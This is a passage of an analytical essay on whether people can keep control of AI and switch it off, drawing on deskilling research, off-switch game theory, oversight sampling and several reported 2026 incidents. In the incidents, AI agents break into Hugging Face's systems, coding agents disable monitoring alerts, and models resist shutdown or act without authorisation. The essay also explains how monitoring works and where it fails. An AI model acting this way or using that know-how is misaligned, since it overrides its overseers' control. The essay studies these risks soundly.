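The US state of Michigan had already delegated more than either of them, with much less advanced technology. From 2013 to 2015, its unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The system found fraud in more than 22,000 cases without any human involvement, and people faced demands for repayment and heavy penalties. The agency later reviewed these cases and found that about 93 percent of the findings were wrong. It stopped letting the system decide alone and repaid millions of dollars.

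Michigan shows that a government will hand serious decisions even to a bad machine, and can take them back. But Kaczynski worried about machines that make better decisions than people do. Such a machine would not produce thousands of wrongly accused people whose complaints force a government to change course.

### What happens to people's skills

Drift becomes hard to reverse when the people who would have to take over no longer have the skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find an adenoma in a larger share of their examinations prevent more cancers, so hospitals use this share, the detection rate, to measure quality.

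Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. The centers then switched it on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

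Before the system arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The cause is even less certain, because the researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. When they adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after AI was introduced.

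Adjusting for differences between patients does not rule out changes in the doctors' work. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warns that factors other than AI might explain the result. Workload is a plausible factor, because busy doctors may spend less time looking. The researchers counted 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 (734 with AI) in the second, an increase of about three-quarters. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking.

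The study also gives no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers before AI was introduced and eight afterwards. These numbers are too small to rule out a difference.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after working with AI. A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), then found no loss. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure needs no laboratory test but is less well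 established than the one used in Poland.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

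These results are compatible with the Polish ones. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors includes both a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the one in Poland, and a rise to about 31 percent. The Polish researchers also tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the system, since it did not improve their results. If they mostly ignored it, it would have done little to weaken their skills.

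Pedersen and colleagues also describe a Japanese study by Okumura and others (2026) in which doctors' detection rates without AI held steady after a hospital introduced it. That study ran for three years, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI performed better later, but they studied only six doctors and used existing records.

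Colonoscopy may also be an unusually favorable case, because the doctor still steers the camera and watches the screen throughout. People who let a machine do the whole task get less practice. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some Turkish high-school students an AI chatbot while they practised mathematics. These students solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than classmates without it, but scored 17 percent lower on an exam taken without help. Another group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers, solved even more practice problems correctly and scored about as well on the exam as the classmates who had practised without AI.

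Adults learning a new skill had similar trouble in a small experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who worked without it. The assistant did not make its users significantly faster.

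Both experiments tested whether people acquire a new skill, not whether they lose an old one. Acquisition may matter more for drift. The bank's loan officers still knew how to judge an application when they retired, but nobody had learned to replace them. A profession could therefore lose its skills within a generation even if no experienced member got worse. The hints that protected the students suggest that this risk depends partly on how people design and use the machine.

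### Has any large system passed the point of return?

There is good evidence that delegation to machines is growing, very quickly in software and more slowly in most other work. There is also good evidence that people can learn less when a machine does a task for them, and weaker evidence that experienced professionals lose skills they already have. No study described here shows that a hospital system, a government or an economy can no longer take back the decisions it has handed to machines.

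The share of decisions that machines make isn't enough to show whether people depend on them, because a country that delegates most decisions may still train officials who could take over. A useful survey would measure how many people could still do the work, how long it would take to train more, and how long everyone else could manage in the meantime.

The Norwegian trial came close to testing this on a small scale. When the clinics took the machine away, the doctors kept finding polyps about as often as before. Anthropic would probably find it harder to do without Claude. Most of its experienced engineers wrote code by hand until recently and could do so again, but their output might fall to roughly its 2024 level, and new employees may never have written code by hand.

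Futures trading may be the large system where people have gone furthest in handing over decisions. The Chicago exchange closed most of its trading pits in 2015, and the people who shouted orders there have moved on. Traders can still enter orders by hand on the electronic system, but nobody has had to find out whether enough of them could do so to keep the market working if the automated programs stopped.

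## Could people still switch the machines off?

In the passage that Joy reprinted, Kaczynski wrote that people could come to depend on machines so heavily that they would have "no practical choice" but to accept every decision the machines made. People can stop a harmful machine only if they notice the harm in time, the machine doesn't prevent them from stopping it, and they can live with the consequences. Kaczynski's remark that turning the machines off would amount to suicide concerns only the third condition, but failing any of the three would leave people without a practical way to switch the machines off.

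### Would people know in time?

Wiener's factory owner could have stopped production at any time, but he learned too late that he should have. AI companies have begun to build alarms meant to reveal such problems earlier. In July 2026, during a security test, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the alarm system the company set up afterwards. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough programs, which examine what the model did and any reasoning it wrote down.

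OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a possible problem. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI has therefore decided in advance that staff should pause when they are unsure. It estimates that monitoring increases the computing power needed for the monitored work by roughly 20 percent.

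An hour is quick enough to catch a model that is slowly looking for a way out of a test, but it would have been too slow for the flash crash, when share prices fell and mostly recovered in less than half an hour. Alarms also work only if the machines don't tamper with them. Vedomosti's *OpenAI начала обучать модели ИИ в офлайн-формате* (2026) reports that on 21 October OpenAI disclosed cases in which agents working on coding tasks had weakened or switched off alerts in its internal monitoring system.

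An alarm that goes off when a boundary is crossed would not detect a gradual handover of decisions to machines, because no single delegation crosses one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promises in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that his company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks the company would discover this and then stop.

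### Would the machines allow it?

Machines with lasting goals tend to have a reason to stay on. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would still leave its off switch alone. The machine it considers is of a kind proposed by co-author Stuart Russell, one that works for a person's benefit but is unsure what that person wants.

In the game, the machine moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the person by disabling the switch or some other means. It can propose the action and wait for her to approve it or switch the machine off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

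Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth +4 to a person with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking her is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5, or 0.4 on average. If the machine defers to her and she judges correctly, she approves the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 4, or 2.4 on average. The machine therefore does better by letting her switch it off, even though it has no rule requiring it to obey. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors prove that this holds whenever the machine is unsure whether an action is good or bad, as long as the person judges correctly.

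People also make mistakes. If the person errs with probability e, she approves a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 5 × e = 2.4 − 4.4e.

Once e passes about 0.45, this is less than the 0.4 the machine gets by acting at once. So a machine can have a reason to defer to someone who is wrong quite often, but only if it is very unsure whether the action is good. The table keeps the stakes the same and varies the probability that the action is good.

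| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 2.40 | 45% |
| 80% | 2.20 | 3.20 | 24% |
| 95% | 3.55 | 3.80 | 6% |
| 99% | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let an unaccompanied toddler switch it off on the way to preschool. A gradual shift to machine decision-making could put adults in a similar position. Machines would have less reason to defer to people, because the machines' long records of success would justify more confidence and people who had lost their skills would make more mistakes. Bypassing people gives better results on average if the machine's confidence is justified, but if it is overconfident, people can't switch it off when they most need to.

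Designers could make the machine less certain of its judgments, but a machine that is less certain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Obedience can also make a machine less useful. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts, Smitha Milli and others found that when people are not perfectly rational, a machine that infers what they want can serve them better than one that follows every instruction.

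The game makes several strong assumptions. It assumes that the machine really does aim to benefit the person, that she knows enough to judge the action, and that asking her has no drawbacks and happens only once. It also assumes that her answer is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors acknowledge that a machine with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and only then decide.

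*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a machine can have no reason to obey an order to shut down if its programmers make a mistake in its aim. In Carey's example, there is a 10 percent chance that a sign error makes the machine count a loss of 50 as a gain. A machine with this error treats the harm it is doing as a benefit. A fixed rule that makes it obey solves the problem in the simplest version of the example, but not if the machine can avoid situations where people can give the order. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". This is a serious criticism, because people want an off switch mainly for machines whose designers got something wrong.

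Even a machine with the right aim may have a reason to bypass people if it knows things they don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a machine that has code for deleting files from a person's computer. The code is equally likely to suit the old or the new version of her operating system. The machine knows which code it has, and only she knows which version she uses. The payoffs are as follows.

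| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the machine always asks without saying which code it has, a person with the old system should refuse, because running the code would be worth −1 on average, and a person with the new system should approve. The average result is 1. If the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, so a helpful machine does better by sometimes acting without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational. If it could tell her which code it had, she could always decide correctly and the average would be 2. But people may not understand a full explanation of a complex decision, and Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication can even make the machine defer less.

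Other researchers have changed the game's assumptions about how people and machines reason. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about the machine's beliefs and the person's errors typically unrealistic, and gives a more general rule for when the machine will defer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, confirm that the machine will defer only if it is uncertain about what the person wants, and find that the best strategy also depends on the cost of communicating. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that a machine may mishear an answer, with the same effect as a human mistake. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may also prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. He adds that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously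 makes them maximise expected utility, as the machine in the game does.

Carey shows that if designers give a machine a large reward for shutting down, it will shut itself down even when it is working properly. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that machines meeting a few harmless-looking conditions will often try either to prevent people from pressing the shutdown button or to make them press it, even when doing so sets back their other goals. In simulated tasks, some current language models have interfered with a shutdown procedure to finish their work, though how often they did so depends heavily on the wording of their instructions.

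People can switch off a machine without its cooperation unless it can stop them. The staff of a data center can still cut the power, and a machine that runs only there would have to deceive them or get someone's help to stay on. But a shutdown would also cut off every hospital and bank that depends on the data center.

### What stopping would cost

Suppose a machine that handles a country's payments develops a fault, and people expect it to do 30 units of harm if they leave it running. Stopping it would do 10 units of harm, mostly through delays, if people can still process payments themselves, but 100 if they can't, because employers and shops would have no other way to move money.

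| | Let the machine continue | Stop the machine |
|---|---|---|
| People can still do the work | 30 | 10 |
| People can no longer do the work | 30 | 100 |

Stopping the faulty machine saves 20 if people can still do the work themselves but loses 70 if they can't, in which case a sensible government would leave it running. Kaczynski was right at least that people who can't do without the machine have no good reason to switch it off, even though the switch works equally well in both cases.

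Stopping becomes rational again if the expected harm exceeds 100. A fault with a 40 percent chance of doing 300 units of harm would be enough, since its expected harm is 120. People who have lost their skills can therefore still use the switch against a catastrophe, but they have to tolerate any expected harm below 100, compared with 10 for people who kept their skills.

The calculation also changes if the harm continues. If the machine does 30 units of harm every year and shutting it down does 100 units once, leaving it on for four years does more harm than a shutdown. But a government that looks only one year ahead will keep postponing the shutdown, because each year it compares 30 units of harm with 100.

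Turning the machines off would amount to suicide only if it did so much harm that nothing the machines might do could be worse. Nobody knows how much harm a whole society would suffer without machines it relied on, but smaller stoppages provide some evidence.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software. Windows computers that received it crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. The disruption was far out of proportion to that share because many large organizations used CrowdStrike. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations and some American emergency call centers lost their systems.

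CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to restart many of them by hand and delete the faulty file. By 25 July the company reported that about 97 percent of the Windows computers running its software were back online. Delta Air Lines took longer than its rivals to recover and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its system for assigning crews could not catch up.

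Apple and Linux computers kept working, as did Windows computers without CrowdStrike's software. Some hospitals went back to paper records, and airline staff in India wrote boarding passes by hand. People could do this because they still knew how to do the work by hand and had to keep it up for only a few days.

The computers that failed were ordinary ones, not AI systems making decisions. The failure shows that losing a small share of machines can be expensive when important institutions use the same product. It also shows that a sudden, unplanned stoppage need not be anything like suicide. But everyone was waiting for the computers to come back, so the failure is weak evidence about whether people could manage without them for good.

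### The pauses of 2026

Companies have also stopped AI work on purpose. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped all work on its research computers in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each piece of this work to decide what could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and a program strengthens whatever led to success.

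OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. OpenAI also slowed the release of Astra, a model it thought might be dangerously good at attacking computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had held back one of its own models for this reason before.

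Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks over the summer, after its models had taken unauthorized actions (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

In September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after one of them got onto the internet through a mistake in its settings. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* dates this to 2 September, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) gives 20 September and reports that training stopped for the rest of the month. OpenAI resumed on 1 October, replacing live internet access with stored copies of web pages and simulated websites. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that the company expects to need more pauses as the technology develops and new problems appear.

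On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. He attributed the delay to a higher safety standard rather than to any incident, and said he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Smaller-scale research continued (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

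Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's training delay, because they never saw the original start date and will not see when training begins. It also points out that Anthropic released new models in September and November as usual. But it concedes that something probably was delayed, because Anthropic mentioned the delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

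These pauses show that companies can notice a problem, stop some of their most valuable work and start it again under different conditions. Stopping set them back, since six weeks matter when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the companies paused training, testing and release, not services that society depends on, so no hospital lost its records when OpenAI stopped a training run. Their position was like that of the people in the payments example who can stop without much loss.

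The companies' reluctance to stop for longer also has little to do with dependence. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from it. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, as Axios notes. Competition can thus discourage people from switching machines off long before they depend on them.

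### Making it cheaper to stop

It is too strong to claim in general that people would have "no practical choice" but to keep the machines running. The claim holds when switching them off would do more harm than people expect from leaving them on, but people can do a good deal to make switching them off less harmful.

People can keep enough trained staff to take over from the machine. In the payments example, such a reserve reduces the harm from stopping the machine from 100 units to 10. If a fault would do 30 units of harm, the reserve prevents 20, because people without one would let the machine run. If a fault would do 200, the reserve prevents 90, because people would stop the machine with or without one. If a fault that serious had a one in twenty chance of happening each year, the reserve would be worth up to 4.5 units a year for that risk alone. A ministry that considers only minor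 faults will therefore undervalue its reserve.

A partial shutdown can also be much less disruptive than a complete one. If the machine miscalculates pensions but handles wages correctly, people could stop only the pension payments. This works only if the designers kept the two tasks separate and the fault has not spread. OpenAI's change in October was another kind of partial shutdown, which removed internet access but kept the training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier doubted that cutting the connection would be worth the burden for a company acting alone. He expected that research teams would practically have to move into the data centers. A large stored collection of web pages let OpenAI resume training without a live connection.

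The collection is a substitute system, which takes over some of what people would lose by stopping a machine. A second payments machine from another company could do the same. People would still rely on machines in general, but they could reject any particular one. However, a substitute is useless if it has the same fault as the machine it replaces, as it might if both companies had built their machines on the same AI model. Some computers kept working in July 2024 because they did not have the faulty software.

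## Can people stay in control while machines do most of the deciding?

Kaczynski offered two possibilities, that machines make all their own decisions or that people keep control over them. Most large organizations already run in a third way. The owner of a chain of shops decides what the chain is for, how much its managers may spend and which risks they may not take, and she looks at the results every few months. She leaves almost all decisions, such as the price of milk and who works on Sunday, to her managers, but she isn't at their mercy because she can see how they are doing and can dismiss them.

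People who expect human control to last usually imagine machines as managers. In their view, whoever sets the terms the machines work under and can enforce them has control, even if machines make nearly all the decisions.

### The case for lasting control

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform society but reject the idea that it is like a separate species.

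Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability (what it can do) from its power (what it can change in the world). A program that plans a bank's lending expertly has no power over the bank's money until someone connects it to the accounts. People grant passwords, budgets and legal authority, and can grant them separately and in small amounts, so a very capable machine could have very little power. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) adds that many limits on AI are, and should be, outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. If a hospital requires two pharmacists to release a dangerous drug, that rule still applies when the ordering software becomes more capable.

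They also expect people to have time to work out such limits. AI does good or harm when people put it to use, and that takes much longer than inventing it. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan describes how factory owners first put electric generators where their steam engines had been, with poor results. They took about 40 years to learn to rearrange the whole factory around electric power. He thinks reorganizing work around AI will also take decades.

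Human work would change in the meantime. In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that most future tasks will consist of telling AI systems what to do and controlling them. His keynote compares these workers to crane operators, who stay in charge although the machine does all the lifting. He also compares them to the crew of a modern ship, where engines have replaced the rowers but many specialists work out where to go and how to get there. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineering to begin with. Engineers still have to decide what to build and understand the result well enough to take responsibility for it.

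Firms may also have their own reasons to keep machines under control. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors owned, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis the following year. Cruise's rival Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding. Here the less careful firm lost out to its competitor, unlike in the game where both firms drop human review. But a car crash is easy to see, and customers would find it much harder to notice that a bank no longer had anybody who understood its loans.

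This argument is stronger than Samuel's 1960 reply to Wiener because it would still hold if machines did things that nobody had put into them. But it depends on people being able to withhold power from a capable machine. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used their capability to gain power on their own when they broke into Hugging Face's computers, which nobody had given them access to.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They argue that known methods would have prevented the break-in and that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately. But they write that controlling AI agents is "not a solved problem" and will need continued investment as the agents improve. A year earlier they had thought that control "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needed no scientific breakthroughs. They remain cautiously optimistic.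 They want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and standards for how AI companies organize themselves.

The forecast of slow change is also in dispute. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI systems take over AI research. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything. If AI companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50%. Narayanan answers that many obstacles are outside the laboratory. Clinical trials, for example, can take 10 to 15 years however clever the researchers are. This is a good reason to expect slow progress in medicine, but a weaker one for computer networks, where the Hugging Face agents needed only days.

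When machines replaced muscles, people moved to work that used their brains. In another objection to the crane comparison, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what is left for brains to do once machines replace them too. A crane operator can see whether the load has landed in the right place, but someone who supervises a machine's judgment often needs similarly good judgment to tell whether the machine was right.

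Narayanan does not think people could safely delegate everything to AI. He says a future in which AI systems own and run companies and hire and fire people is "already dystopian", whether or not the systems are aligned. His optimism therefore depends on people refusing to delegate some things, which he expects to take hard political work. He and Kapoor say their view is as much a prescription as a prediction. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they proposed making society more resilient instead of giving governments extraordinary powers over AI. They acknowledged that governments had so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

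Narayanan has felt tempted to delegate to AI in his own work. He describes a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they have not mastered and then lose what little skill they had. His remedy is to learn a task before using AI for it. He spends about ten hours a week on learning and trying out new ways of working. An employee with a daily quota may not be as free as a professor to set aside that time.

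### Machines that stay unsure

Stuart Russell would build part of the control into the machine by keeping it unsure of what people want. "The Off-Switch Game" shows why such a machine may let people switch it off. Its behavior over a longer period depends on how it learns what people want, and in *Human Compatible* (2019) Russell proposes that it learn this mainly from how they behave.

Suppose a machine books a woman's travel and initially thinks it equally likely that she cares most about price or about speed. It assumes that somebody who cares about price would take a slow, cheap train instead of a fast, expensive flight four times out of five, and that somebody who cares about speed would do so one time out of five. After she has chosen the train three times, the probability that she cares most about price is

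0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520, or about 98 percent.

The machine now has little reason to ask her before it books. This is what she wants from an assistant if it has inferred her preferences correctly. But suppose she takes the train because she is afraid of flying. The machine's possible explanations don't include that fear, so each trip makes it more confident in a wrong explanation. When an airline offers a ticket cheaper than the train, the machine books the flight.

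Russell proposes that a machine should never become completely certain about what people want and should allow for preferences nobody has told it about. Designers then have to decide how much doubt to build in. A machine with too little doubt stops asking too soon, while one with too much asks about everything, and its owner either switches it off or gets used to clicking "yes". Developers also do not train today's leading models to Russell's design, so his proposal gives no assurance about the machines people already have.

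### Reasons and responsibility

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in the 2010s because they feared that armies would satisfy a weaker rule by having a soldier press a button whenever a light came on. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it precisely, with two conditions, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

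One proposed condition for human control, called tracking, is that a system's behavior must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. Suppose a flood closes a town's only factory and many borrowers miss a payment. If the bank's directors would want to give these borrowers more time, a lending machine that meets the condition gives them more time. A machine that treats every missed payment as a sign of dishonesty fails the condition, even if an employee approves each letter it sends.

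The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand both what it can do and that they are morally responsible for what it does. Tracing failed at the bank where nobody could judge loans any more. It was clear who had signed the contract, and the directors would have been blamed for a disaster, but none of them understood the machine.

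Neither condition requires anyone to watch each decision, so the definition supports the idea that people can keep control while deciding little themselves. A machine that tracked people's reasons would stop when they had good reason to stop it. But if its tracking failed, they would need another way to stop it, which the two conditions do not guarantee. The essay *Keep The Future Human* uses the same phrase more strictly. It calls for people to make the key decisions themselves and for guarantees that limit what the machine does on its own. Each guarantee should state the probability of an event and give a reason to believe that number, as in other fields where safety is critical.

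### Who has the information?

Someone who owns several shops depends on reports to know whether her managers are doing well. If the managers write those reports, she may have very little control over the shops even though she keeps all her legal rights.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. If the boss succeeds, she chooses for herself. If only the subordinate succeeds, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly would probably be worse.

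The same model can describe a person and a machine. Let E be the probability that the person has identified the best option, e the probability that the machine has identified the option that suits its own aims, and a the probability that the machine's choice is also the one the person would have wanted. If neither has identified an option, nothing happens. The machine has real authority in a share (1 − E)e of cases, and the person gets the option she wants in a share E + (1 − E)ea. The results below assume that e is 95 percent.

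| How often the person knows what is best | Machine's real authority | She gets what she wants if a = 90% | She gets what she wants if a = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38% | 94% | 79% |
| 5% | 90% | 86% | 50% |

As the person loses her knowledge, the share of cases the machine effectively decides rises from 38 to 90 percent, although she still signs every decision. While the machine's aims mostly match hers, her results get only slightly worse, and the time she saves may well seem worth it. But if the machine's aims later move away from hers, she gets what she wants in only half of cases, compared with 79 percent if she had kept her knowledge. If the machine also reports on the results, she may not discover the change.

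Shareholders of the American energy company Enron had the formal right to replace its board at any time. But Enron's managers hid large debts in separate partnerships, and its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions of dollars from the company as a consultant. By the time shareholders understood the accounts, in late 2001, Enron was nearly bankrupt.

AI systems that advise managers can acquire real authority in the same way. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that this can happen when a system proposes the options and frames the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off. He also tested whether managers could get a different recommendation when circumstances gave them a legitimate reason to want one. He gave models 20 scenarios with two options each, and compared Meta's Llama before and after alignment training. The trained version was much less able to change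 its recommendation. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. A firm can change its instructions to such a model but not the training, which the vendor controls.

Some rigidity in a model is desirable, since a model that anyone could persuade to do anything would be dangerous. But if the machine recommends the same option under five different descriptions of a problem, a manager may take this as evidence that the option is right, when the consistency may only reflect how the vendor trained the model. To keep real authority, people need a source of information that the machine does not control, such as their own inspectors or customers who can complain directly to a person.

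### What a sample can catch

Random checks are the simplest independent source. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions a day and one person checks 200 of them, chosen at random. In an eight-hour day she has 2.4 minutes for each. If 1 percent of the machine's decisions are wrong, each check has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing, so the probability that the sample contains at least one error is about

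1 − 0.99^200, or 87 percent.

She will see only about two of the day's 100 errors, and the other 98 will go through. But she can use her checks to estimate how often the machine is wrong. Over 30 days she makes 6,000 checks and should find about 60 errors. If the machine's error rate rises to 2 percent, she should find about 120, which is too large a difference to be luck. She can then have the machine repaired.

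Now suppose the machine makes one disastrous decision, such as sending the company's entire reserves to a fraudster. She checks 200 of the day's 10,000 decisions, so there is a 2 percent chance that her sample includes this one. If such a decision comes up once a year, she can expect to see one every 50 years. To have an even chance of seeing it, she would need 5,000 checks a day, which is work for 25 people. And if she checks decisions only after the machine has carried them out, finding the disaster will not bring the money back. Random checking therefore lets people control common errors but gives them almost no control over rare disasters.

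People can do better by choosing what to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends considering factors including how easily somebody can verify a task's result and whether anyone can undo it. Sending an email, unlike drafting one, is irreversible. If only 150 of the 10,000 decisions are payments large enough to ruin the company, the person can approve all 150 in advance and still make 50 random checks. A fixed daily limit on the machine's payments would protect the company even while she slept.

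But a rule about large payments would not apply to a thousand small ones to the same fraudster. In the flash crash, an inspector looking at any single trade would probably have found nothing wrong.

It also matters whether the machine's failures follow a pattern. Narayanan gives the example of an agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time. If it always succeeds at the same tasks, a firm can give it those and leave the rest to people, but if it might fail at any task, somebody has to check everything. His team examined models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability, which includes this kind of consistency, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

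### How well do people review machines?

The 87 percent figure holds only if the person recognises every error she looks at. If she recognises only half of them, her chance of noticing at least one on a given day falls to 63 percent. Evidence from real reviewers suggests that failing to recognise errors is a serious problem.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice, and when they do overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. He also found that promising human review makes it easier for an agency to introduce a faulty algorithm and lets it blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Before an agency could use an algorithm,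 Green would require it to submit evidence for public review that the proposed oversight works.

The broadest evidence on accuracy comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, while there were signs of gains in tasks that involved creating something. Working together produced better results than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better.

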